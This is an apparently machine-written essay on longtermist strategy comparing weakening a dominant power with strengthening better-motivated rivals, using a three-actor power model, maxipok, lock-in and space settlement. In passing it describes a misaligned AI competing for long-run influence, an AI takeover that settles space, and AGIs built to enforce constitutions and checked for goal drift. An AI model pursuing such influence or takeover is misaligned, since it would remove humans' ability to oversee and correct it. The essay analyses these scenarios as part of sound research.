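# Weakening a Dominant Power or Strengthening Its Better Rivals: Strategies for the Long-Run Balance of Power under Existential Risk

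## The question and the terms it needs

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the distant future matter greatly. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the AI research group Forethought, describes strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their impact on the long-term future. Longtermists care about the distribution of power because whoever holds power at certain moments may settle what happens for a very long time afterwards. This becomes a practical problem when the strongest actor does not aim at the general good. Longtermists could then try to reduce that actor's power or help better-motivated rivals gain a larger share.

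### A three-actor example

Suppose the world contains 100 units of power, where a unit stands for some mix of wealth, weapons, technology and allies. A large power, A, holds 60 units. Its leaders wish nobody harm, but they do not care how life goes for people outside A or for people born later. A smaller power, B, holds 25 units and would use resources much better than A would. A third power, C, holds the remaining 15, and its intentions are unknown.

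Weakening means reducing A's power directly, by denying it technology or by using sanctions, sabotage or force. Strengthening means raising B's power through growth, technology, alliances or greater resilience. Suppose weakening destroys 20 of A's units and strengthening adds 20 to B's.

| | A | B | C | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 (60%) | 25 (25%) | 15 (15%) | 100 |
| After weakening A | 40 (50%) | 25 (31.25%) | 15 (18.75%) | 80 |
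| After strengthening B | 60 (50%) | 45 (37.5%) | 15 (12.5%) | 120 |

Both strategies leave A with half the world's power, but they divide the other half differently between B and C. Because shares always sum to one, B and C together gain the ten percentage points that A loses. Weakening A divides those points in proportion to the shares B and C already had, so B gains 6.25 and C gains 3.75. Strengthening B gives it 12.5 points, ten from A and 2.5 from C. If C would use its share harmfully enough, weakening A makes the future worse even though B also gains.

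The proportional split is also generous to B, because C may be the neighbour that moves into the territory and markets A can no longer hold. If C captured all 20 units, A would have 40, C would have 35, and B would still have 25.

None of this shows up with only two actors. If A has 60 units and B has 40, destroying 20 of A's units or adding 20 to B's leaves each with half the total. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), written for the think tank RAND, uses a two-actor frame of this sort, with the United States and China as the primary actors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. A two-actor frame may suit a race between two clear leaders, but it leaves out power that passes to anyone else.

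A will also react, and may react differently to each strategy. Sabotage and sanctions are hostile acts that invite retaliation. B's growth is less openly hostile, but it can frighten A too, particularly if it seems likely to end with B in charge of everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says that countries might steal the trained model, take short-cuts on safety, or launch military strikes if they expected somebody else's AGI project to turn into a world government. A could respond to B's rise in any of these ways.

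The choice also depends on what an actor can achieve. A handful of countries might have leverage over A; Forethought mentions threats to restrict essential components for semiconductor manufacturing. A charitable foundation has no such leverage, but it might be able to pay for research in B. B, however, might lack the people or competent institutions to absorb the help. The table gives each strategy the same 20 units for comparison, but there is no reason to expect the same effort to produce 20 units of both.

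### Relative and absolute power

An actor's absolute power is what it can do with its own resources, and its relative power is how those resources compare with others'. Strengthening B lowers A's relative power from 60% to 50% without changing A's absolute power.

Relative power matters most when actors divide resources. An actor's share of the future is the fraction of all long-run resources whose use that actor or its successors decide. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that nearly all of those resources lie outside the solar system. A country's share of today's world economy is therefore at best a rough guide to its share of the future. The two are linked through events such as the settlement of space, when, in one scenario in *Beyond Existential Risk*, groups would divide territory in rough proportion to their power at the time.

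Absolute power matters more for destroying things. If ten units' worth of nuclear weapons can ruin civilisation, A can do so whether it has 60 units of power or 40. Weakening A removes this danger only if it removes the particular capabilities that create it. Strengthening B leaves a world with 120 units of power, which could mean better defences or more weapons, depending on what B builds.

Lock-in is important because today's shares would matter much less if they were bound to keep changing. Lock-in means entering a state of affairs that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A constitution, a set of values or a distribution of power could become locked in. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

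### Dominant actors, singletons and balances of power

A dominant actor holds, or is on course to hold, more power than any rival can check. It need not be a state. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that nearly 70 percent of respondents expect the leading AI companies to gain the most political leverage from AI among nonstate actors. That leverage falls short of dominance. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of AGI developer to become a de facto world government, because the company's government starts with far more hard power and can take it over.

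The most extreme form of dominance is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that very fast AI progress could produce such a lead. One project might then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and keep everyone else out of space. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and says that nobody yet knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be.

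An actor that used such an advantage to the full would become a singleton. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or even a universal moral code that people enforced on one another. In a balance of power, by contrast, several actors of comparable strength coexist and none can dictate to the others.

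Either a balance or a singleton could be the better outcome. Bostrom says a singleton can solve coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that may defeat a world of independent powers. But he worries that everything then depends on one power. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and better-run societies nearby can serve as a model for reformers. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because it has no neighbours.

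Competition can also lead to bad outcomes. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes "evolutionary" futures, in which rivalry pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than foraging did. Farmers grew in number and tended to win fights over territory, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future. A balance of power therefore carries this risk unless it comes with strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage.

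How far each strategy goes therefore matters as well as its direction. Taking power from A moves the actors towards a balance. Adding power to B does the same at first, but adding enough makes B the new dominant actor, and the outcome then depends heavily on having judged B correctly.

### Why existential risk changes the question

In an ordinary contest for shares, the prize survives. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced a class of dangers for which this is not true, those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is an event of that kind, and existential risk is the chance of one. The loss must be permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

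*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts existential catastrophes into human extinction, permanent stagnation, the ruin of a civilisation that had already reached technological maturity, and "flawed realization", where humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way. Permanent rule by A could count as flawed realization if A were bad enough. If A merely wasted a third of what it controlled, the loss would be enormous by any present standard but hardly "drastic" in Bostrom's sense. How much danger is worth accepting to displace a dominant actor therefore depends partly on whether that actor is an existential risk or a lesser long-run problem.

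The stakes are large even on modest assumptions. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 human lives of normal length are still to come. A struggle between A and B that ended in extinction would forfeit all of them and leave neither side with a share of anything.

The framework in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) can be used to estimate roughly how much risk a better division of power could justify. It defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. The expected value of the future is the product of the two. If the probability of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, the product is 8%. MacAskill notes that, on those numbers, raising the value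 of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk altogether, since either change raises the product to 10%.

The same arithmetic can run the other way. A campaign that gave B a larger share, and so raised the value of survival from 10% to 12.5%, would break even if it cut the chance of survival from 80% to 64%. This is an alarming amount of risk to tolerate, and it follows from assuming that the future will be poor by default. Suppose instead that a surviving future is worth 60% of the best. The same gain of 2.5 points then justifies a fall in survival only from 80% to 76.8%. People who disagree about how good the future will be under A can therefore disagree sharply about how hard to push against it, even if they agree on every fact about the present. (The sum also takes for granted that life under A is better than nothing. If A would fill its share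 with suffering, extinction is no longer the worst result.)

The gain must also be real, which is doubtful when force is used. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. If A, B and C fight for control of the whole future, and each one's chance of winning equals its present share of power, B has a 25% chance of winning everything. Its expected share is therefore still 25%, and the war has added some risk of extinction. Anyone who favours such a fight needs a reason to think that the better side's chance of winning exceeds its share of power.

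Concentrating power can reduce existential risk and still be the worse choice overall, so safety should not always take priority. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests this rule on a hypothetical choice about world government, in which bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable ever after. The future is worth 99% of its full value in expectation without the government and 95% with it. Under maxipok, altruists should still choose the government because it removes the extinction risk.

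### Where the question comes from

Both strategies appear in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He argued that powerful states should be ready, as a last resort after persuasion and pressure, to strike a country that insisted on developing self-replicating nanotechnology without adequate regulation. He also wrote that technologies which help attack and defence equally are worth having when responsible countries develop them, because they increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. In 2020 a framework for longtermist decisions rated actions by how they change actors' benevolence, intelligence and power, which implies that giving the wrong actors more power does harm. In 2025 and 2026 Forethought turned to how good the future would be if humanity survived, and who would control it. By November 2026 its newsletter, *ForeWord*, had discussed whether the United States could use a lead in rocket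 launches to lock its rivals out of space.

No longtermist text appears to directly compare weakening a dominant actor with strengthening its better rivals. The closest texts address one half of the problem. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* considers what leadership by the Chinese Communist Party would mean for human flourishing and for the risks of misaligned AI and war. *Impact of US strategic power on global well being* examines American rivalries, including those with Iran and North Korea, to judge whether more American power would help. On rule by one person or a few, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* notes that "careful analysis is scarce" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more broadly that longtermists sometimes underweight the tools of economics, public choice, political science and law, and that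 using them tends to make bad futures look less likely. Any comparison of the two strategies has to draw on those fields, and on studies of technology races and AI geopolitics that mostly address other questions.

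## How power today could become a share of the long-run future

Longtermists have a reason to care about the shares of power held by A, B and C only if those shares carry over into the long-run future. The argument that they do has three premises: actors will at some point divide the resources of the long-run future roughly in proportion to the power each holds at the time, the division will last, and each actor will use its share according to its own values. If these premises are true and B's values are better than A's, moving power from A to B before the division improves the long-run future, whether or not it prevents a catastrophe.

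In an extreme case, B would make the best possible use of whatever it held, while A and C would produce nothing of value. With the original shares, the future would be worth 25% of the best possible one. First destroying 20 of A's units would raise this to 31.25%, and adding 20 units to B's instead would raise it to 37.5%. Humanity survives in all three scenarios.

### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

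Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, counts against this kind of work. *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts that Bostrom had earlier argued that risk-neutral utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Someone who follows maxipok has no reason to prefer a future worth 37.5% of the best one to a future worth 25% if both avoid existential catastrophe.

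*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that the rule depends on a claim it calls Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and nothing anyone does can lead to a future in between. If that is true, differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters, so almost the only useful thing altruists can do is shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk would be a less useful tool if many roughly equally plausible futures varied continuously in quality.

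One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that decent societies might keep improving until they are nearly ideal. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time, and MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity pulling in objects that pass close enough. If so, a civilisation good enough to reach 1% of possible value would eventually reach perhaps 90%. Today's division of power would then hardly matter, because A would eventually use its share about as well as B.

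MacAskill and Assadi answer with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it to protect his present aims. They also consider a subtler version of the hope, based on wealth. A person's appetite for personal comforts tapers off as he gets richer, while his appetite for doing good may not. Somebody who owned a galaxy and had even a weak wish to do good might therefore spend nearly all of it on doing good. This would be very good news about A, whose leaders wish nobody harm. But some selfish appetites do not taper off, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth satisfies them all. Moral appetites can also be mistaken, and A's leaders might fill their galaxies with temples to their preferred god.

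Value might also have a low ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with minimal suffering among animals and artificial beings. By common-sense standards, this already has a large part of the value that any future could have. If common sense is right, B could come close to the ceiling with a tiny share, and more power for B would add little. But badness does not seem to have a similar limit. A hell ten times larger seems many times worse, perhaps ten times. If so, with roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, a cruel owner could do far more harm than a kind one could do good, and keeping power away from the cruel would matter more than giving it to the kind. In the three-actor example, this is more of a concern with C, whose intentions nobody knows, than with A, which is indifferent.

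The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If nearly all the likely alternatives have less than a thousandth of its value, a future without valorium is close to worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones. Research on perception, however, finds that sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so large increases in input produce modest increases in feeling.

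### When several owners share the future

A more general reply to Dichotomy is that different groups may own different parts of the future. Suppose only valorium matters, and only one group makes it. As MacAskill and Assadi point out, the future's value then depends on how much that group owns, and it can lie anywhere from about zero to the maximum. The same is true if most societies become nearly ideal but a few never do. Individuals may also split their budgets, spending part on themselves, part on real goods and part on things they wrongly think are good.

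This reply assumes that several owners coexist. If the struggle for power ends with one winner, the future may be dichotomous after all. B's expected share could still be 25%, so a longtermist who maximises expected value should care about B's power just as much. But if A's rule would be close to worthless, preventing A from winning counts as reducing existential risk, so someone who follows maxipok should favour it too.

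In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his Effective Altruism Forum posts, Cotton-Barratt objects that the attack on maxipok is aimed at a very strong version of the rule and so has to tie it to a very strong version of Dichotomy. He finds a weaker claim more plausible, namely that most lock-ins that take the world away from the best outcomes leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so followers of maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He grants that an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a useless one is an exception.

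That exception covers much of what could happen between A, B and C. Futures worth 25%, 31.25% and 37.5% of the best possible future are all above 10%, so none would be a catastrophe by this standard, yet the best of the three is 50% better than the worst. The objection is stronger if B is less admirable than it looks. If even B would achieve only a few per cent of the possible value with its share, every division of power among the three would yield less than 10%. Improving the values of whoever ends up with power would then matter much more than shifting power between them.

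Maxipok also has the practical advantage of being a goal that rivals can share. The governments of the United States, China and Russia might all agree to avoid ending the world, because none of them would gain from it, but they are much less likely to agree on which of them should own most of the future. A longtermist who takes sides on that question gives up this advantage.

A future with a great many owners has a different problem, because reforming any one of them changes little. Suppose 10,000 groups hold equal shares, and each has an even chance of using its share perfectly or wasting it. The total will then be very close to 50% of the maximum, typically within about half a percentage point. Reforming one worthless group adds only a hundredth of a percentage point. All surviving futures would be worth about the same, so people today could mainly influence whether humanity survives long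 enough to reach the division. MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists attend to any decision that changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, and reforming one group in 10,000 falls well short of that.

The calculation assumes that the groups get their values independently, which is doubtful. If 6,000 of them were offshoots of A, with A's constitution and A's designs for artificial minds, they would behave much like a single group with 60% of everything. Today's balance of power can therefore matter even in a future with many groups, if those groups inherit their values from a few earlier ones.

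### Whether a division would last

Many people doubt that any shift in power today could matter in a million years. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a strong intuition that the effects of what people do "wash out", often within years and especially over centuries and millennia. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and new technologies have repeatedly upset the balance of power. Extinction seems to be an exception because it is permanent. If the intuition is right, longtermists should work on preventing extinction rather than on changing the balance of power.

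Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that although history has been in constant flux, it need not remain so. A roulette ball likewise moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after they were gone. Advanced AI might remove each of these limits.

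The most detailed example is a constitution that an AGI enforces. Forethought, drawing on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a global hegemon could set one up. The hegemon trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives it the means to do so, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that do not. The hegemon stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all. The working copies will learn and change, so the hegemon occasionally restarts the original to check whether their goals have changed. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

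This does not require a dominant actor. Forethought notes that a single country could enforce a constitution in the same way at home, and the arrangement would last if the country kept a stable share of world power. Other technologies would also help a regime last. Rulers who did not age would not need successors, and Forethought imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also design its future citizens to approve of it, so that none would rebel.

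The weak point is that an enforcing AGI has to keep learning to be useful. New evidence could change how it applies words such as "harm" or "person", and the original copy may misjudge cases that nobody imagined when the hegemon trained it. A constitution's wording could stay the same while its practical effect changed greatly. A's present values would then have less influence on the distant future, even if A's successors stayed in power.

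Space is the other main route to a lasting division. Conditions are defence-dominant when a holder of territory can keep it against a much stronger attacker. On Earth such periods have always ended, because attackers eventually found ways round castles and trenches. Star systems may be different, and *Beyond Existential Risk* lists four reasons: the enormous distances between them, the difficulty of hitting a target across light years, the defender's ability to surround itself with dust clouds, and the threat to destroy the resources an attacker wants. If these advantages are permanent, whoever first acquires a star system can keep it for as long as they like. Owners might sell or give away systems, but final ownership would still depend heavily on who acquired them first.

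The link between power and territory depends on how territory is first allocated. Forethought considers a finders-keepers rule, which would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction, which would favour whoever was richest. If A had plenty of money but few rockets, it would do much better under the auction. A principled procedure, such as a treaty on space resources, could weaken or break the link between power and territory.

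All this could come soon after an AI-driven burst of technological progress. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Hutchinson is less sure that early settlement would lock anything in, because better probes launched later might overtake the first ones. A head start therefore matters little unless the first probes travel close to the speed of light. If one group's probes leave at half the speed of light and a rival's leave ten years later at 99% of it, the rival takes the lead after about ten light years. But if the first group's probes travel at 99.9% of the speed of light, a rival starting ten years later would need about 10,000 years to catch up, even at the speed of light itself.

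Power can also become permanent in stages. In what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that can count on ten years in office uses them to secure another twenty, then uses those to secure forty more. Each step needs only the technology available at the time. Forethought adds that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the distant future if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into the institutions that follow. If this is right, today's distribution of power could matter for the long-run future decades before anyone can make it permanent.

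In a reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill put rough numbers on the comparison with extinction. He gave less than a 1% chance that some event by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50% chance that some event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. The first figure is low because he expects that an AI that took over would settle space itself, and that another intelligent species would probably evolve if humans died out. Both figures are one philosopher's judgements, and the second includes effects that nobody can foresee. MacAskill concedes that it would be lower if the effect had to be predictable, but he doesn't think it would fall enough to close the gap. Choosing between A and B requires predicting the effects, because shifting power to the wrong side would have an equally lasting effect.

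Preventing extinction may be less unusual than it seems in having permanent effects. Hutchinson accepts that saving humanity this decade achieves little in the long run if humanity dies out a few decades later. The benefit is permanent only if the risk of extinction eventually becomes very low and stays low. People who expect this usually point to space settlement, since no single disaster could easily reach everyone if humanity spread widely enough. Ben Millwood observed in a comment on Hutchinson's post that settlement might preserve the settlers' ideas and social structures in the same way.

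Rivals may also undo a shift in power before it becomes permanent. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats history as a contest in which nations, religions, firms and families try to make the future resemble themselves. Anyone who helps B should therefore expect opposition, and might achieve more by joining a strong alliance than by acting alone. The post also gives evidence that most alliances neglect the distant future. Financial returns have long been well above economic growth rates, so a patient alliance could have bought future influence cheaply by saving and reinvesting, but few seem to have done so. B could take advantage of this neglect, as could A or C.

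### Whether rivals can copy each other's strategies

Even if the eventual division is permanent, shares could change a great deal before it happens. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a condition under which they would stay roughly the same. The name comes from a mathematical proof that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make a harmless extra move and then use that strategy.

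Suppose an AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could split into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred should end up with equal amounts, and humans should still have 99%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever the AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something equivalent and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano calls influence flexible when its holders can decide later what to use it for. If the assumption holds for the three powers, B's 25% today is worth about 25% of the future in expectation.

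Christiano says that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the reverse. If people with common values gain by working mainly with each other, people with rare values cannot gain as much in the same way. Similarly, B can use any strategy that works for an actor with a quarter of the world's power, but not one that works only for an actor with more than half, so A's share might grow simply because it is already large. If so, weakening A and strengthening B would both be more urgent, because a gap that can be closed today might be too wide to close later.

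Christiano regards the assumption as a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people care about things other than influence over the distant future, such as hospitals, holidays and pensions. Suppose B puts only half of its power into long-run influence while A and C put in everything. A, B and C then compete with 60, 12.5 and 15 units, so B's expected share falls from 25% to about 14% and C overtakes it. Outsiders who strengthen B would also lose half of their effect, unless B spent the extra power differently.

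Threats are another problem. In Christiano's example, a group with 1% of the world's power threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The other 99% cannot copy this, because they do not want the world destroyed. Less extreme actors can gain from the same asymmetry by using dangerous technologies that more careful actors avoid. If B would use the future well partly because it cares whether there is one, it is likely to lose out in such bargains. Copying can also come too late, since if A develops a way to disarm everyone else at once and uses it, learning afterwards how A did it will not help B.

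Christiano points out that, besides imitating a minority, a large majority can stop it from doing something harmful. This helps most when the dangerous actor is small. In the example, A holds 60% of the world's power, so B and C together could not rely on this option.

### Values devoted only to expansion

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk called "Can goodness compete?" about a deeper way strategy-stealing could fail. Good values might lose because of their content, even if people could make AI systems pursue the goals they give them. Carlsmith expects machines to do almost all kinds of work better than humans, but he does not think this settles who controls the future, because machines could work on behalf of human values.

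Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from wasteful competition such as an arms race. Both sides in an ordinary arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so a reliable agreement would help them both. An agreement does not help against a rival who wants the waste for its own sake. His example is an actor with "locust-like" values, which aims only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next. An actor that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even making paperclips, would not copy this, because nothing would be left to use.

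Good actors also have more ordinary handicaps. Carlsmith mentions a refusal to lie or cheat, the need to protect frail human bodies, and the time that careful people spend thinking before they act. These apply to a country like B more directly than locusts do. If B holds a long public debate about what to do with the stars while A launches its probes, B may lose territory because of its habit of deliberating, which would also have made it a good owner.

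Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from values like these. Authorities might ban the creation of locust-like agents, or limit space settlement, population growth and the build-up of weapons. He finds this frightening because somebody would have to enforce the limits everywhere, and the enforcer could become a tyranny or stop growth and discovery. A balance of power avoids a single enforcer but makes such limits harder to impose. Weakening A to create a balance may therefore leave nobody able to stop a small group that cares only about expansion.

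Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt how serious the problem is. In questions after the talk, he admitted that the argument is a little unfair because he could pick the rival's values from all possible ones, and real competition may never produce the worst case. A world of pure expansion would still need intelligent agents to build its spaceships, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, that world might not be empty. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, because who wins depends on the environment, as it would if a shark fought a gorilla in water or on land.

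The main reply is defence-dominance, the idea that conflict in space would favour defenders. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought this was about 80% likely, and concluded that ignoring the locusts altogether might lose about 20% of the future's value. Attackers would have to send their forces a very long way, so an owner who arrived first could be fairly safe after devoting a small fraction of its resources to defence. The commenter acknowledged serious exceptions. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, so defending them would take far more resources. The commenter also saw perhaps a 40% chance that some future agent could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached.

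The figure of 20% assumes that expansionists take everything if attack is easy and nothing if defence is easy. But easy defence only protects territory that an actor holds, and the expansionists' advantage is in reaching new territory first. If their probes are 1% faster and leave ten years later than everyone else's, they take the lead after about a thousand years and can claim almost everything beyond that point. If all probes travel at very nearly the speed of light, no rival can be 1% faster, and burning a galaxy for extra speed gains almost nothing. The reply therefore depends on probes being this fast as well as on defence being easy.

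Strong defences would also protect bad owners. If C filled its star systems with suffering, B could not invade to stop it, however much larger B had become. Anyone who wanted to keep C from owning those systems would have to act before C reached them.

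## What makes an actor benevolent, and whether power changes it

The three-actor example was based on the assumption that B would use resources better than A. In practice, somebody has to judge whether this is true, often on poor evidence, and it has to stay true after B has become more powerful.

### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, published a framework that rates actors on three factors (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020, *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*). Benevolence is how well an actor's moral beliefs or values fit the goal of improving the expected value of the long-term future. Intelligence is the intellectual abilities and factual beliefs that help an actor make and carry out plans in line with its values. Power is the non-intellectual means of carrying out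 plans, such as wealth, political office, persuasiveness and physical force.

The framework's rough scale of benevolence ranks actors highest if they are moved purely by impartial altruism and give welfare the same weight whenever and wherever it occurs. A typical person, partly selfish and partly guided by common-sense morality, ranks in the middle. Unusually mean or selfish people rank lower, and terrorists, dictators and active sadists rank lowest. Factual errors do not affect an actor's rank. Someone who campaigns against nuclear power because they sincerely believe this helps future generations may be as benevolent as someone who works on existential risk. If the campaign does harm, that counts as a failure of intelligence under this framework.

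MichaelA and JustinShovelain illustrate the factors with an island where all that matters is reaching a forest and avoiding a pit of lava. A cruel leader might take the group to the lava on purpose, and a kind leader who is wrong about where the lava is might take them there by accident. Charisma and a good supply of food would make the mistaken leader more likely to get them there.

Extra power therefore does harm when an actor's combined benevolence and intelligence fall below some threshold. Extra intelligence does harm when the actor's benevolence is below some threshold, because it helps the actor pursue bad goals more effectively. But intelligence can change which plan an actor chooses, while power mostly changes how well the actor carries it out. Better information might make the kind leader turn round, but more food would not. For this reason MichaelA and JustinShovelain consider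 added intelligence safer than added power, and added benevolence safer than either. Power can still improve an actor's choice of plan, since a rich actor can pay researchers to find faults in its plans.

Nobody knows where the thresholds lie, and they depend on what an outsider provides. It might be safe to teach a selfish but not sadistic government more about which global problems matter most, even if teaching it more biotechnology would be dangerous.

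Under this framework, B's good intentions are not enough to justify strengthening it. If B's leaders want to benefit every country and generation but believe this requires the fastest possible technological progress, helping them gain influence may be a mistake. Weakening A matters most if A is both badly motivated and competent, because competence lets a bad actor do more harm with its power.

Some options could also make everyone safer without changing anyone's share of power. A's leaders presumably do not want to die in a pandemic, so explaining the risks of engineered viruses to them could help. Cutting off scientific contact to weaken A would give up this option, and might leave A almost as strong but less well informed.

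The type of power also matters. A scientist who gains standing under strict rules about reproducible results cannot easily use that standing to promote false results, and a politician who gains office through elections has to keep voters reasonably content. But money and weapons are useful for almost any plan. Someone who is unsure whether B is benevolent could therefore prefer to strengthen its universities and courts, although these would add less to its share of power in the short run.

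### Self-interested and mistaken actors

A's leaders are self-interested, in that they wish nobody harm but care little about outsiders. Such rulers would mostly leave an empty future, in which resources that could have supported flourishing lives support very little. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how destructive ideologies could shape the future, supposes that most people with purely selfish aims would be content with a galaxy or two. They might then give away most of the universe or sell it cheaply, unless their selfish desires never tapered off.

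Selfishness can also do terrible harm when exploiting other people is profitable. The essay lists the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium among the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and attributes it mainly to greed. Whether a selfish A would leave an empty future or a harmful one may therefore depend on whether it needs anybody's labour. If A used artificial minds that could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, self-interest would be enough to cause harm on an enormous scale.

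Mistaken actors mean well but get something important wrong. Better information can correct a factual mistake, but moral mistakes are harder to find, and a society could make one without noticing. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people would have to try hard to bring one about. A well-meaning B that pursued lesser goods might therefore leave a future with almost as little value as A's would have, although B would be more willing to listen to criticism. A moral mistake could also cause vast suffering, for example if B filled star systems with artificial workers that it wrongly believed could not suffer.

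### Fanatical and malevolent actors

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. All three are matters of degree, and the most dangerous fanatics show all of them strongly. A Nazi who held his beliefs tentatively might still change his mind. Strong moral conviction alone does not count as fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence.

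Fanatics could leave a future that is mostly empty or one with vast suffering. Many have what the essay calls "fussy" preferences, which rule out nearly every way of arranging the world. A regime that regarded happy artificial minds as abominations would refuse to create them or let anyone else do so, and most of its territory might stay empty. Fanatics also often believe that their enemies deserve to suffer, and they may count a great many people as enemies. With advanced technology, they could punish those people on a vast scale, perhaps forever.

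The essay supports this second worry with a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. The survey identified people who agreed that humanity should create hell for the evil if hell did not exist, chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the worst people, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Of those included, 11–14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

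These disturbing figures are weak evidence of what anyone would do. The questions were abstract, the online samples were not representative, many people contradicted themselves, and the analysis left out about two thirds of the participants. At most, the survey suggests that the wish for extreme punishment is common enough that some rulers of any large state, including B, might share it.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of four personality traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration, psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists take pleasure in other people's pain. A merely callous ruler might govern much like a selfish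 one and leave a mostly empty future. A sadist would be far more dangerous because he would want suffering for its own sake, and if he ruled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him.

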